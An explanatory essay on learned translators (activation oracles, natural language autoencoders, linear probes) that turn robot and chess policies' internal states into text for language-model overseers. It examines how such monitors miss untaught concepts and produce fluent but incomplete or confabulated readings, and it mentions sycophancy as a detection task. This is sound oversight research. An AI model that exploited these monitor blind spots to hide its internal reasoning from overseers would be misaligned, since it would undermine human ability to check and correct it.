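# Internal concepts a learned translator cannot name: a blind spot for language-model overseers

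## What does a learned translator do between a policy and a language-model overseer?

In machine learning, a policy is a system that turns observations into actions. For example, a warehouse robot's controller turns camera images and wheel readings into motor commands, and a chess network turns a board position into a probability for each legal move. Between input and output, a neural policy computes long lists of numbers called activations. The list at a given moment is the policy's internal state, or h. Training shapes these numbers to help the policy choose good actions, and nobody designs them to be readable.

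A language model can oversee such a policy, watching it and stepping in when something looks wrong. Language models suit this job because they can apply written rules, take context into account and explain an alarm to a person, but they cannot read h. A learned translator is a second trained model that takes h as input and produces text, or answers questions about h, for the overseer to read.

An overseer that watches only the policy's behaviour can't detect a problem, such as a swerve, until it has already begun. Developers of language models have a related worry about outputs. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers expect to catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. A robot controller writes nothing down, so its internal state is the main place to look for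 a warning before it acts.

### The monitoring chain

A warehouse robot is carrying a tall crate down an aisle. Many times a second, the policy takes in sensor readings, computes h from them, and uses h to compute a motor command. The translator reads a copy of h and writes a line of text. The overseer reads that line along with whatever else its operators supply, such as a camera feed, the work order or a speed log. It then allows the command, stops the robot or escalates to a person. That decision affects where the robot goes, and so what its sensors pick up next.

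Suppose that three directions in h matter here. A direction is a pattern across the numbers, and the strength of the pattern shows how strongly the policy represents the thing in question:

h = a · (carrying a load) + b · (person nearby) + s · (this load will shift if I brake) + everything else

The phrases in brackets are glosses for the reader; the policy has no words for any of these directions. It learned the third direction from many runs in which crates slid. The engineers trained the translator on only the first two directions, perhaps because they did not know the third existed.

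Now a person steps into the aisle. The overseer reads "carrying a load, person nearby" and orders a stop, as most safety rules would recommend. The robot brakes and the crate topples towards the person. The text left out the fact that mattered, even though the policy's state contained it. The harmful command was also the one an uncertain overseer would normally fall back on.

### How people build translators

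The simplest design is a fixed list of concept detectors. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) built one for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess network. Their concepts, such as king safety, came from Stockfish 8, an older engine that scores any position on each of them. For each concept, they collected the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring positions out of 200,000, ran them through Leela, and fitted a linear boundary between the two groups of internal states. The direction perpendicular to that boundary is the detector. To comment on a move, their system computes how much each concept's score changes and passes the concepts that changed most to GPT-4o, which writes the comment.

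The same method works on robots. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted linear detectors to four vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Each detector computes Wᵀx + b, where x is the policy's internal state averaged over its input positions, and W and b are fitted to examples with known answers. The detectors recovered facts about the robot's state and its coming actions, and were generally more accurate about its state. But the researchers chose every feature in advance. Likewise, a detector list for the warehouse robot would include "person nearby" only because somebody thought of it.

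Activation oracles replace the list with open questions. An activation oracle is a language model trained on labelled examples to answer questions about another model's internal state. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt containing a question and some placeholder tokens, then add the internal state v to the oracle's own activation u at each placeholder, after rescaling v to match:

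u′ = u + ‖u‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers as it would any other prompt. Its training examples, about a million in all, cover questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a text's sentiment is positive, and predicting the text just before or after the point where the state was recorded. The researchers knew every right answer because they had the text that produced each state.

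A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, is a pair of models whose main training uses no question-and-answer labels. One model writes a description z of the internal state h, and the other tries to rebuild h from z alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two together to minimize the average of ‖h − rebuilt h‖², reasoning that a description good enough to rebuild the state must contain much of what the state held. They present this as a way around a limit of supervised translators, which can learn only from cases where researchers already know what a state encodes.

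### The translator's vocabulary

A translator's vocabulary, in the narrow sense useful here, is the set of distinctions between the policy's internal states that training has tied to differences in text. A translator built on an English-language model can write "shift", "crate" and "brake" as easily as any other word, but this is very little evidence of what it can read from those states.

In the robot's case, take two moments with the same load and the same person nearby. At one of them the shift direction is off (s = 0) and at the other it is on (s = 1). If the translator has learned to write different text for the two, the distinction is in its vocabulary. If the text depends only on a and b, it is not, and then no amount of intelligence in the overseer will recover it from the text. In symbols:

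P(s = 1 | text, a, b) = P(s = 1 | a, b)

Suppose one load in twenty would shift under braking in conditions like these. An overseer with only the translation should put the risk at one in twenty whether or not the policy's state registers the danger. The translator might write "the load may shift", since loads do shift and a language model's training text describes it. If it writes that equally often in both cases, the sentence reflects general knowledge about loads and gives the overseer no information about this one.

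A translator's vocabulary need not match the list of things in its training set. Karvonen's oracles, for example, could sometimes recover facts that fine-tuning had put into a model, although they had never trained on a fine-tuned model's activations. How far a given translator's vocabulary extends beyond its labels must therefore be tested and can't be inferred from how well the translator writes.

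### Where the words come from when the policy has none

Translators of language models start with a large advantage because they can be built from the model they translate. A language model already turns internal states into words, so a copy of it contains much of the connection a translator needs, whereas a copy of a chess network can only produce moves. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the activations of the model it was built from, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both halves of an NLA as copies of the model under study.

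A translator apparently doesn't need to be a copy of the model it reads, or even come from the same family. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small network that converts one model's internal states into inputs for another, and had a language model with 4 billion parameters read the states of an 8-billion-parameter model from a different family. After several rounds of training, answers based on the smaller model's readings scored 0.624 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.608 when the larger model read its own states by the same method.

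A learned translator needs text paired with internal states. In that experiment, the pairing took almost no work, because each of the 165,760 states came from running a passage of text through a language model, and the passage itself served as the label. Even the NLA needs pairs at the start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that untrained copies produced nonsense, so they first trained them on states paired with written summaries of the text behind each one. A robot's internal states come from pixels and joint angles, so a person or program has to supply the sentence that goes with each state. Whatever those sentences leave out has no obvious way into the translator's vocabulary.

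An early example of the problem comes from outside robotics. *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues, 2023) used an adapter to connect a language model to vectors that summarise people's taste in films. An algorithm had learned these vectors from ratings alone. To get descriptions for training the adapter, the researchers picked five films each person liked and five they disliked, and asked another language model to describe someone with those preferences in ten bullet points. The adapter then learned to produce the description from the vector. But the model that wrote the descriptions was not given the vector, so if the vector recorded a pattern in someone's ratings that the ten titles did not reveal, the training text left it out.

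The closest existing work to a learned translator for a policy that does not work in language is also about chess. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) joined a Leela network of 240 million parameters to a small language model. They froze both and trained only the bridge between them, plus new tokens for the squares and pieces. They trained on questions whose answers a program could generate and check, such as which pieces stand on the g-file, which can give check, and which attack a given square after a sequence of up to eight moves. The bridge therefore learned to read board facts out of Leela's internal states. Those states probably contain more than board facts, since Leela plays at a near-superhuman level without searching ahead.

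The strategic prose came later, from explanations that GPT-5.6-Sol wrote for 15,000 positions. Bhaskar and colleagues filtered these for illegal moves and mistakes and used them as a starting point. Repeated rounds of search and retraining then improved the system to an estimated rating of 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster. The method clearly produces good chess explanations, but it is indirect evidence about oversight, because the evaluation covered playing strength, success on puzzles and the coherence of the prose. A system could do well on all three while leaving much of Leela's state unmentioned. Bhaskar and colleagues also suggest applying the method to robotics, but for explanation rather than monitoring.

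Vision-language-action models are an in-between case. Some of them produce movements with a network that began as a language model and may retain part of its link to words. That link may not be reliable, because developers define the training objectives mostly over physical movement and leave the policy to learn how movements relate to language (*Lost in Reconstruction*, 2026). Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) encountered a practical consequence in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. Researchers often name a feature inside a language model by checking which output words it promotes, but in a robot policy the same feature promotes a movement.

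So Jin and colleagues named features from recorded behaviour. Their software finds key moments in the path of the robot's gripper, groups similar moments into events, and scores each internal feature by how its activity changes around them. For one of their two policies, a vision-language model also wrote a short phrase for each event. They note that this method misses changes that don't alter the gripper's path, such as an object slipping. The crate example is worryingly similar, because "this load will shift" may leave no trace in the robot's motion until the robot brakes.

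Other work explains policies without translating their internal states. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a team of language models to route a user's question to existing analysis tools, which can show, for example, which variables mattered or what would have happened under a different action. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train language models to explain agents' decisions, and find that the explanations help readers predict those decisions. Both methods could be useful to an overseer, but neither can replace reading h when the policy represents a danger that has not yet affected its actions.

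There appear to be no published examples of activation oracles or NLAs on robot controllers as of December 2026. Researchers have put detectors on robots and a question-trained bridge on a chess network, but almost everything else known about learned translators comes from language models reading language models. Applying those results to the warehouse assumes that sensor data can be paired with text about as thoroughly as text can be paired with itself, and the work above gives little reason to believe that.

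### What the overseer can end up with

When the shift direction is active and the translator has no words for it, the overseer could find itself in one of three positions.

The overseer could get a silent misreading, which is a fluent translation that is wrong or incomplete about the shifting load and gives no sign of the error. "Carrying a load, person nearby" is incomplete. "Carrying a secure load, person nearby" is worse, because the translator has filled the gap with something plausible but false. Both kinds of error occur when translators read language models. Zhao and colleagues illustrate them with a sentence about a 2002 awards ceremony, which a translator might reduce to "an award ceremony was held" or translate with the wrong host. Fluent text can still be wrong. In the chess commentary study, human raters gave GPT-4o working alone 0.84 for fluency and 0.36 for correctness, on scales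 from 0 to 1. Adding the concept detectors and the chess engine's evaluation raised correctness to 0.60 and fluency to 0.91.

The overseer could instead get a signal that only flags the state as unusual. That would at least prompt some caution, but the overseer still wouldn't know whether to brake or keep rolling, which is the decision it has to make in the aisle. The signal also works only if the state is rare, and in a warehouse full of badly stacked crates, the shift direction might be active every few minutes.

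The remaining possibility is a report that some content is untranslatable, such as "carrying a load, person nearby, and another active part of the state that this translator cannot describe". The report still would not mention the crate, but it would show that the description was incomplete, so the overseer could call a person or look for more evidence before choosing whether to brake or roll on. For this report to be accurate, the translator (or some tool beside it) has to detect that part of h is untranslated, which is a different skill from translating.

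Anthropic already uses translations of this kind to audit language models before release. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) reported two such audits, but warned that the explanations NLAs produce can be wrong. It also said that NLAs need too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every state they read. In December Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. That work concerns language models, where the paired text is plentiful and the translator can start as a copy of the model it reads.

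## Do policies form concepts that a translator cannot name?

Policies do form concepts that a given translator has no text for, and the shifting crate is an ordinary example. It is much harder to show that a policy has a concept that human language has no words for, and the best evidence for that comes from a chess study with four participants. The difference matters because engineers can add missing data by collecting more labels, but they can't write a label for something nobody knows how to describe.

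### Four ways for a concept to go unnamed

Sometimes the concept has an ordinary name, and the translator cannot name it only because the training pairs left it out, as happened with the shifting crate. A chess translator trained on king safety and material would have the same trouble with a fork, where one piece attacks two others at once.

Other concepts have no short name but can be explained in a paragraph. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. White moves a bishop to g5, Black chases it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, a square it could have reached directly. The detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen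 for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. A translator that writes one short line per state would drop most of this explanation. A robot might have a similarly complex concept, such as a load that shifts only if the robot brakes while turning left with the heavy boxes on top. Language can express such concepts, but the translator would need room for longer outputs and paragraph-long labels for thousands of states, which few people will write.

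A concept can also cut across human categories. Suppose one direction in the robot's state is active for wet cardboard, loosely wrapped pallets and half-full drums, because all of these start to move a moment after the robot brakes. A translator trained on labels such as "cardboard" and "drum" would split up this group. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, report a chess rule of this type. They asked language models to write rules that hold more often in winning positions than in losing ones, and one model's rule counts material only on the 16 central squares from c3 to f6. Players have no common word for that quantity, though a sentence can define it. The rule came from a language model, not a chess network, so it only illustrates the idea. Such concepts are hard to name partly because existing words group things differently. Once somebody works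 out what the members of the group have in common, a phrase may be enough.

Finally, there may be concepts that no human yet holds. The usual example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. A robot might pick up on a pattern of wheel vibration before a skid that no engineer has noticed. More labelling would not help, because labellers have no words for a concept they don't have.

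### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts of this last type in AlphaZero, which suits the purpose because it plays far better than any human and never trained on human games. It is also a policy that does not work in language, so the results apply here without having to be extrapolated from language models. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations.

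The search provides the raw material. From a given position it produces a preferred line of play and various rejected lines. The researchers recorded the network's internal state at each step of both, written h⁺ₜ for the preferred line and h⁻ₜ for a rejected one, and looked for a vector v that solves this problem:

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · h⁺ₜ ≥ v · h⁻ₜ for every step t

The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong along the preferred line as along the rejected one. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. To reduce noise, the researchers added rejected lines that branch off at later points. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. They also started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves, so that the search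 would favour ideas the program had learned late.

Unlike the detectors in the previous section, this method doesn't require anyone to name a concept in advance. But it produces a large number of vectors, many of which represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues used two filters.

The teachability filter checks whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where the preferred line satisfies the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the finished network's top move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained it to imitate the finished network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For the concepts they report, students learned faster from these prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.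 The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, which may include concepts that AlphaZero uses but that are hard to teach in this way.

The novelty filter compares two sets of directions, one drawn from the network's internal states on human games and the other from its states on AlphaZero's own games. Each concept vector gets a score:

novelty(v) = error when rebuilding v from the human-game directions − error when rebuilding v from the AlphaZero-game directions

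The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

### What the extra directions count

To decide where in AlphaZero's network to look, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from human games through it. They then measured the rank of the resulting internal states, which is the number of independent directions in which those states vary. At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main trunk, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. At layer 23, which feeds the choice of move, it was 6,771 and 6,544. Two smaller layers in between showed almost no difference. The raw board positions also had nearly equal ranks (728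 and 730), so greater variety in the input does not seem to explain the differences at layers 19 and 23.

The 412 extra directions at layer 19 can't be read as 412 concepts that humans lack, because both ranks come from AlphaZero's network. The human figure describes how that network responds to positions from grandmaster games, not what grandmasters know. The comparison can therefore overcount or undercount the concepts humans lack. AlphaZero's games may reach unusual positions that add a new direction to the internal state even though any strong player could describe them in a few words. AlphaZero may also apply a concept that no human has to a position from a human game, and the comparison would then count that concept as human. A direction also need not correspond to one concept. The novelty score has the same problems because it uses the same two sets of states. The ranks suggest that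 AlphaZero's play involves content that is unfamiliar from human play, but they don't show how much of it would be hard to put into words.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues found stronger evidence that the concepts were unfamiliar by testing four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster was given a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles built from the prototypes, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

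| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players found 13 of AlphaZero's 52 moves at first and 24 of 51 later. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The low starting scores are also informative, because some of the best players in the world missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves.

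The improvement is harder to interpret, because the grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts or may have learned that these puzzles usually have strange answers. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but think it less likely for players who already look for unobvious moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but the study had none. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

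It matters for a learned translator that the grandmasters learned from positions and moves, with no verbal explanation from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues struggled to put the concepts into words for readers. They gloss one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. That phrase fits many ordinary positions, so an overseer reading it would learn little about the state it was examining. Single positions were easier to explain. For example, one grandmaster explained clearly that a queen move stops a knight, protects a pawn and prepares a later pawn advance. But nobody could describe well what the positions had in common, which is what the vector represents.

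### Human concepts inside chess networks

Chess networks also contain many concepts that humans have names for. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) fitted sparse linear probes to the network, which are detectors that read a concept from a small share of the activations. They tested the components of Stockfish's evaluation along with 116 concepts of their own. The probes detected many of these accurately, including whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. They also predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. AlphaZero had no human games to copy from, so it must have learned these concepts because they help in chess. That is encouraging for translators, since a robot controller might likewise learn concepts such as weight and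 distance because they help in a warehouse.

Probes for a few concepts never scored much above zero, and others scored poorly even at their best, such as the one for how many pawns stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop. A disproportionate share of the poorly read concepts involved pawns. The probes themselves may be the cause, since a probe limited to few activations does badly with information spread over many squares. Accuracy on threats and material balance peaked in early layers and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and discards it or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

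McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe disagreed most with Stockfish's score. In all 12 outliers that the probe rated too favourably for White, Black's queen was open to capture, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search plays the exchange out, while AlphaZero's network has to account for it. So each program has a concept that people would call "how well White is doing", but the two concepts have different boundaries. A translator trained on Stockfish's scores would give AlphaZero's concept the same name and be wrong about these positions.

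Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline with depth in a different network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). Their best probes scored around 80–85% in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They describe the deeper layers as increasingly alien. McGrath's more mundane explanation also fits these results, since a network about to output a move may no longer need a record of which side controls the centre.

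Lomasov and colleagues also fitted probes on standard chess and tested them on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorized openings useless. The best probe's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% on knight outposts, and from 77.2% to 72.9% on control of the centre. The abstract gives the overall drop as 10–20%, but the results show falls of about 1 to 12 percentage points across all concepts and methods. With only 40 positions per concept, the smaller falls could be noise. The larger ones might mean that the network never learned the general concept, or that the probe learned a shortcut specific to standard chess. Either would be a problem for an overseer, because a translator could have the right word for a concept and still stop applying it correctly when the environment changes.

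All of this evidence is limited because a probe measures how much of a human concept is present in the network, not how much of the network human concepts cover. A policy could contain every concept in a chess textbook and many others. McGrath and colleagues tried to break the internal states into factors without using any labels. They could interpret some, such as which squares the opponent's pieces can reach, but most of the factors in later layers remain uninterpreted, as Press and Golubev note.

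### An agent that draws its own map

Researchers can sometimes look directly at an agent's categories. Ma, Nguyen and Xu (2025), in *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions*, worked with a simulated four-legged robot whose learning algorithm, STAR, divides the robot's world into regions. STAR groups places by what the robot can reach from them, and splits the regions more finely as the robot gains experience. These regions, which have numbers but no names, are a small, real example of categories that a policy forms for its own use.

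Ma and colleagues gave language models a description of the regions and their connections, along with an instruction such as "move right until you pass the wall, then go up". The models had to convert the instruction into a sequence of regions, for example 5 → 11 → 2 → 3 → 4. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with sequences written by experts.

In Ant Maze, where the robot walks around a bend in a corridor, all four language models scored 1 on the coarsest map. On the finest map, Grok scored 0.89, GPT o3-mini 0.87, DeepSeek-r1 0.65 and Claude 3.7 0.34. Ant Fall is harder because the robot must push a block into a pit and cross over it. Scores there dropped to between 0.50 and 0.80 on the second map, then partly recovered as the map became finer. Ma and colleagues trace the drop to an uneven division of the map. One side was a single large region and the other was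 many small ones, so "go right" had no obvious endpoint. When they tested the two halves of the task separately, scores stayed low on all but the coarsest map once the block had moved, apparently because the language model failed to take the new bridge into account.

The experiment translates from language into the agent's symbols, the opposite direction from a learned translator. It is also easier in one respect, because the language models received an explicit list of regions instead of raw activations. Those models date from early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher, but the mismatch in grain would remain. If the policy makes four distinctions where English speakers make one, a translation into everyday English loses three of them unless the translator spells them out.

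### What probes find in robot models

Researchers probing vision-language-action models have so far found only what they looked for. In work by Buurmeijer and colleagues, linear detectors recovered the position of the robot's hand with R² between 0.81 and 1.00 and its orientation with R² between 0.53 and 0.99. Scores for upcoming actions were much lower, and were about a third lower on real-world data than in simulation. A translator built on these models would therefore probably describe the arm's current position better than its next action, which an overseer needs to know to prevent an accident.

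A probe that scores well may still measure something other than what its label says. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to read how far the robot model π0.5 had got through its task, and it reached an R² of 0.95. When they changed the object named in the instruction, for instance from a pear to an apple, but kept the camera images the same, the probe's reading barely changed. It had evidently learned to judge progress from the images alone. Retraining it on examples with swapped instructions fixed this, but R² on the original task fell to 0.33.

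Bhardwaj and colleagues also pushed the internal state along the progress direction to see whether the robot would act as though it were further along. It did not, so the policy may not use that direction. Buurmeijer and colleagues shifted the internal state to change which object a robot chose. With the shift, the robot picked up a banana instead of a metal fork to put in a blender in all 50 trials, compared with 52% of trials without it. This is much better evidence that the policy relies on what the detector reads. But object choice and task progress both had names before the experiments began, and neither method could have found a concept without a name.

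### Are existing words enough?

A translator's failure to name a concept is weak evidence that no words for it exist. UniReps' *Neural Babel* shows this in a toy setting. One network described a selection of coloured shapes to a second network using 12 numbers, and the second network identified the selected shapes with 99.56% accuracy. The selections followed 72 simple rules, such as "red and circle". A translator had a 13-word vocabulary that was enough to state every rule, but it got the rule exactly right only 38% of the time. Of its outputs, 39% were not valid rules, and 71% of the valid ones picked out the correct shapes.

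Press and Golubev's results also suggest that finding the right description is a large part of the problem. They score an explanation of a chess move by whether its ideas hold in new positions that follow from the move and fail in similar positions where the advantage has gone. A perfect score is 1. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.031 when asked for an explanation, because it mostly pointed to superficial facts such as which square a queen stood on. The concept-guided commentary system that Kim and colleagues built on Leela scored 0.051 with the same language model. When Fable 5 first built up a stock of general rules, testing each on 200,000 positions, its score rose to 0.296. Picking the best of the selected rules from eight language models with hindsight gave 0.660. Evidently, better explanations were possible in ordinary chess terms than any single model had found. But the method uses only board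 positions, not a network's internal states, so it can't show that the same terms would capture a network's own concepts.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. If so, familiar words can mislead, because people who read "sentiment" in a description of a network will assume it has its usual meaning. Hewitt and colleagues expect the mismatch to grow as machines overtake humans, and they conclude that people should coin new words for machine concepts.

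They also consider the objection that existing language can describe anything, given enough of it, and largely accept it. A description may exist for any machine concept, but it could be long and cumbersome, like having to explain what a house is each time one comes up. Their claim is therefore more modest than the title suggests, since most of the difficulty is that the descriptions are long and inconvenient. That is still a serious problem for an overseer that must read a new translation several times a second.

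The four grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's concepts from a handful of puzzles, which is a counterexample to any stronger claim that such concepts are beyond human understanding. Hewitt and colleagues also cite them as people who successfully learned alien concepts. But Schut and colleagues had already discarded every concept that another network could not learn, so the result can't show that all of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable. The grandmasters also learned by studying the lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred. Many robot controllers have no such search, and a learned translator gives its overseer only a line of text.

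## What does the translator say about a concept it was never taught?

The translation will most likely omit the concept and describe whatever else is in the state, in fluent sentences that give no sign of a gap. This prediction is based on measurements of language models reading language models, where translators respond to almost every question and get many of them wrong. Some of these translators have recovered facts that their training never covered, so they generalise to some extent, but all of those facts had ordinary names.

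### How a gap turns into a sentence

A translator produces text for every state it receives, even one that contains something unfamiliar, because it was trained on states paired with text. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their activation oracles to express uncertainty, and they report that the oracles often answer even when confidence is low.

Training also limits what the answer can depend on. In the simplest case, the translator computes W h, where each row of W picks out one learned direction, and chooses its words from the result. Adding to h any pattern d for which W d = 0 doesn't change that result, so the text stays the same. Real translators are more complicated, and an unfamiliar pattern may well change their output. But nothing in training makes that change produce the right words. It could just as easily push the text towards a nearby familiar concept, such as "turning left".

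The translator is built on a language model, so it then fills in the detail with what usually comes next in a sentence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspect that this strong tendency is hard for the injected state to override. When they injected the state more strongly, the oracle's score for avoiding unsupported details rose from 79% to 85%. They also think that one of the standard training sets may reward guessing, because many of its questions ask for specifics of a prompt that are hard to recover from the activations, and a model does best on such questions by giving the most likely answer.

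Activation oracles don't receive the length of the watched model's activation, h. They receive h only as ‖u‖ · h / ‖h‖, where u is the oracle's own activation, so multiplying every number in h by ten would leave the input unchanged. As Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, the watched model contributes only a direction.

Rescaling lets one oracle accept states from different sources without separate tuning, and it keeps the input within the range the oracle was trained on. But if a policy's states become unusually long or short in strange situations, the oracle can't use that as a warning. How much this matters is an open question. Many transformers rescale their own states between layers, so length may carry little information in them, but a robot controller with a different design could rely on it. Some translators,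 such as the earlier question-answering decoder LatentQA, keep the length by inserting the raw state.

### Two crates

To combine these steps in the warehouse robot example, we write the robot's state as h = (a, b, s), where a, b and s are the strengths of the load, person and shift directions. We assume that the three directions are perpendicular and that the translator mentions a load when a is above 0.5 and a person when b is above 0.5. As before, it has no text for the shift direction.

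In Case A, the robot is alone in an aisle with a badly stacked crate, and h = (0.9, 0.1, 0.8). The translator outputs "carrying a load, nobody near", which is true. The squared length of h is 0.81 + 0.01 + 0.64 = 1.46. The shift direction contributes 0.64 of that, so by this measure the translator leaves out 44% of the state. If the robot then prepares to brake hard for a pallet in its path, the overseer has no reason to object, and the crate tips over.

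In Case B, the policy represents the same danger as a joint pattern on the two directions that the translator already reads, h = (0.6, 0.6, 0). This is possible because later layers can respond to combinations. For example, a few units could switch on when both numbers are middling and stay off when both are high. Since both numbers are above 0.5, the translator outputs "carrying a load, person near". The two familiar directions account for all of h, so nothing is left over. If the aisle is empty, the translation is also false, and an overseer with a camera feed might notice. But if somebody happens to be standing nearby, the feed won't contradict the translation.

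| Situation | State (load, person, shift) | Rescaled to length 1 | Translation | Unread share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady load, nobody near | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.99, 0.11, 0) | load, nobody near | 0% |
| Case A: load will shift | (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.74, 0.08, 0.66) | load, nobody near | 44% |
| Steady load, person near | (0.9, 0.9, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | load, person near | 0% |
| Case B: load will shift | (0.6, 0.6, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | load, person near | 0% |

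In Case A, the shift direction survives the rescaling, so the oracle receives it but has learned no text for it. The raw state is also a third longer than it would be with a steady load (1.21 compared with 0.91), and rescaling removes that difference. Case B is worse because rescaling gives the shifting crate and the steady crate with a person nearby the same three numbers. Their states differed only in length, so no further training would let an activation oracle tell them apart from this input.

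A tool that measured the unread part of the state would therefore detect something in Case A but nothing in Case B. Both cases are invented, and nobody knows how often real policies resemble Case B. AlphaZero is a milder example of Case B, since its internal estimate of how well White is doing has different boundaries from the Stockfish score that a translator might use to name that estimate.

### Answers that hardly depend on the state

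*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about how oracles behave outside their training. It tests the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen3, a family of open language models, on safety-related tasks.

Many of the answers were too general to check. The researchers asked an oracle 77 questions about 33 pieces of reasoning in subjects such as geometry, physics and logic, and a language model judged 49.4% of the answers to be vague or generic. The conference version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), adds that the oracles confidently made things up when pushed to be specific. An overseer may not notice that a vague answer is unhelpful, because it can still be true. For example, "The robot is handling a load in an aisle" would be true both during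 normal work and in the second before a crate falls.

One of their experiments comes close to the situation in the aisle, because it changes the information the watched model has while keeping the visible words the same. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one missing a fact. For example, one version gives a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gives only its floor area. They then collected 54 snippets, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred naturally and word for word in the model's reasoning about both versions.

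The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing. An overseer reading those answers would learn almost nothing about which problem the model was facing. However, the test assumes that the model's state at those few words still reflects what the problem left out, which may not always be true.

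In another test, the model received an arithmetic problem with no room to write out its reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the answer from the model's state. The oracle produced the numbers 10 and 12 for every problem, including ones whose right answers were 138 and −8369. Jakkli and colleagues caution that the right number may still have ranked high among the oracle's candidates, which they did not check.

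Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen-based oracles often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. On a task about sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user, the original oracle's written answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. They also compared the probabilities the oracle gave to "Yes" and "No", and measured how often a sycophantic case got a higher score for "Yes" than a non-sycophantic one. The oracle scored 0.83 on this measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information that its written answers did not show.

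This makes activation oracles look better as research tools, but it doesn't help an overseer that reads only the text. It also doesn't explain all the poor results. Jakkli and colleagues had used the same measure on their own sycophancy test and got 0.60 at best, on only 20 prompts. A simple detector trained on the same activations scored 0.77, which is probably too high because they tested it on its training data.

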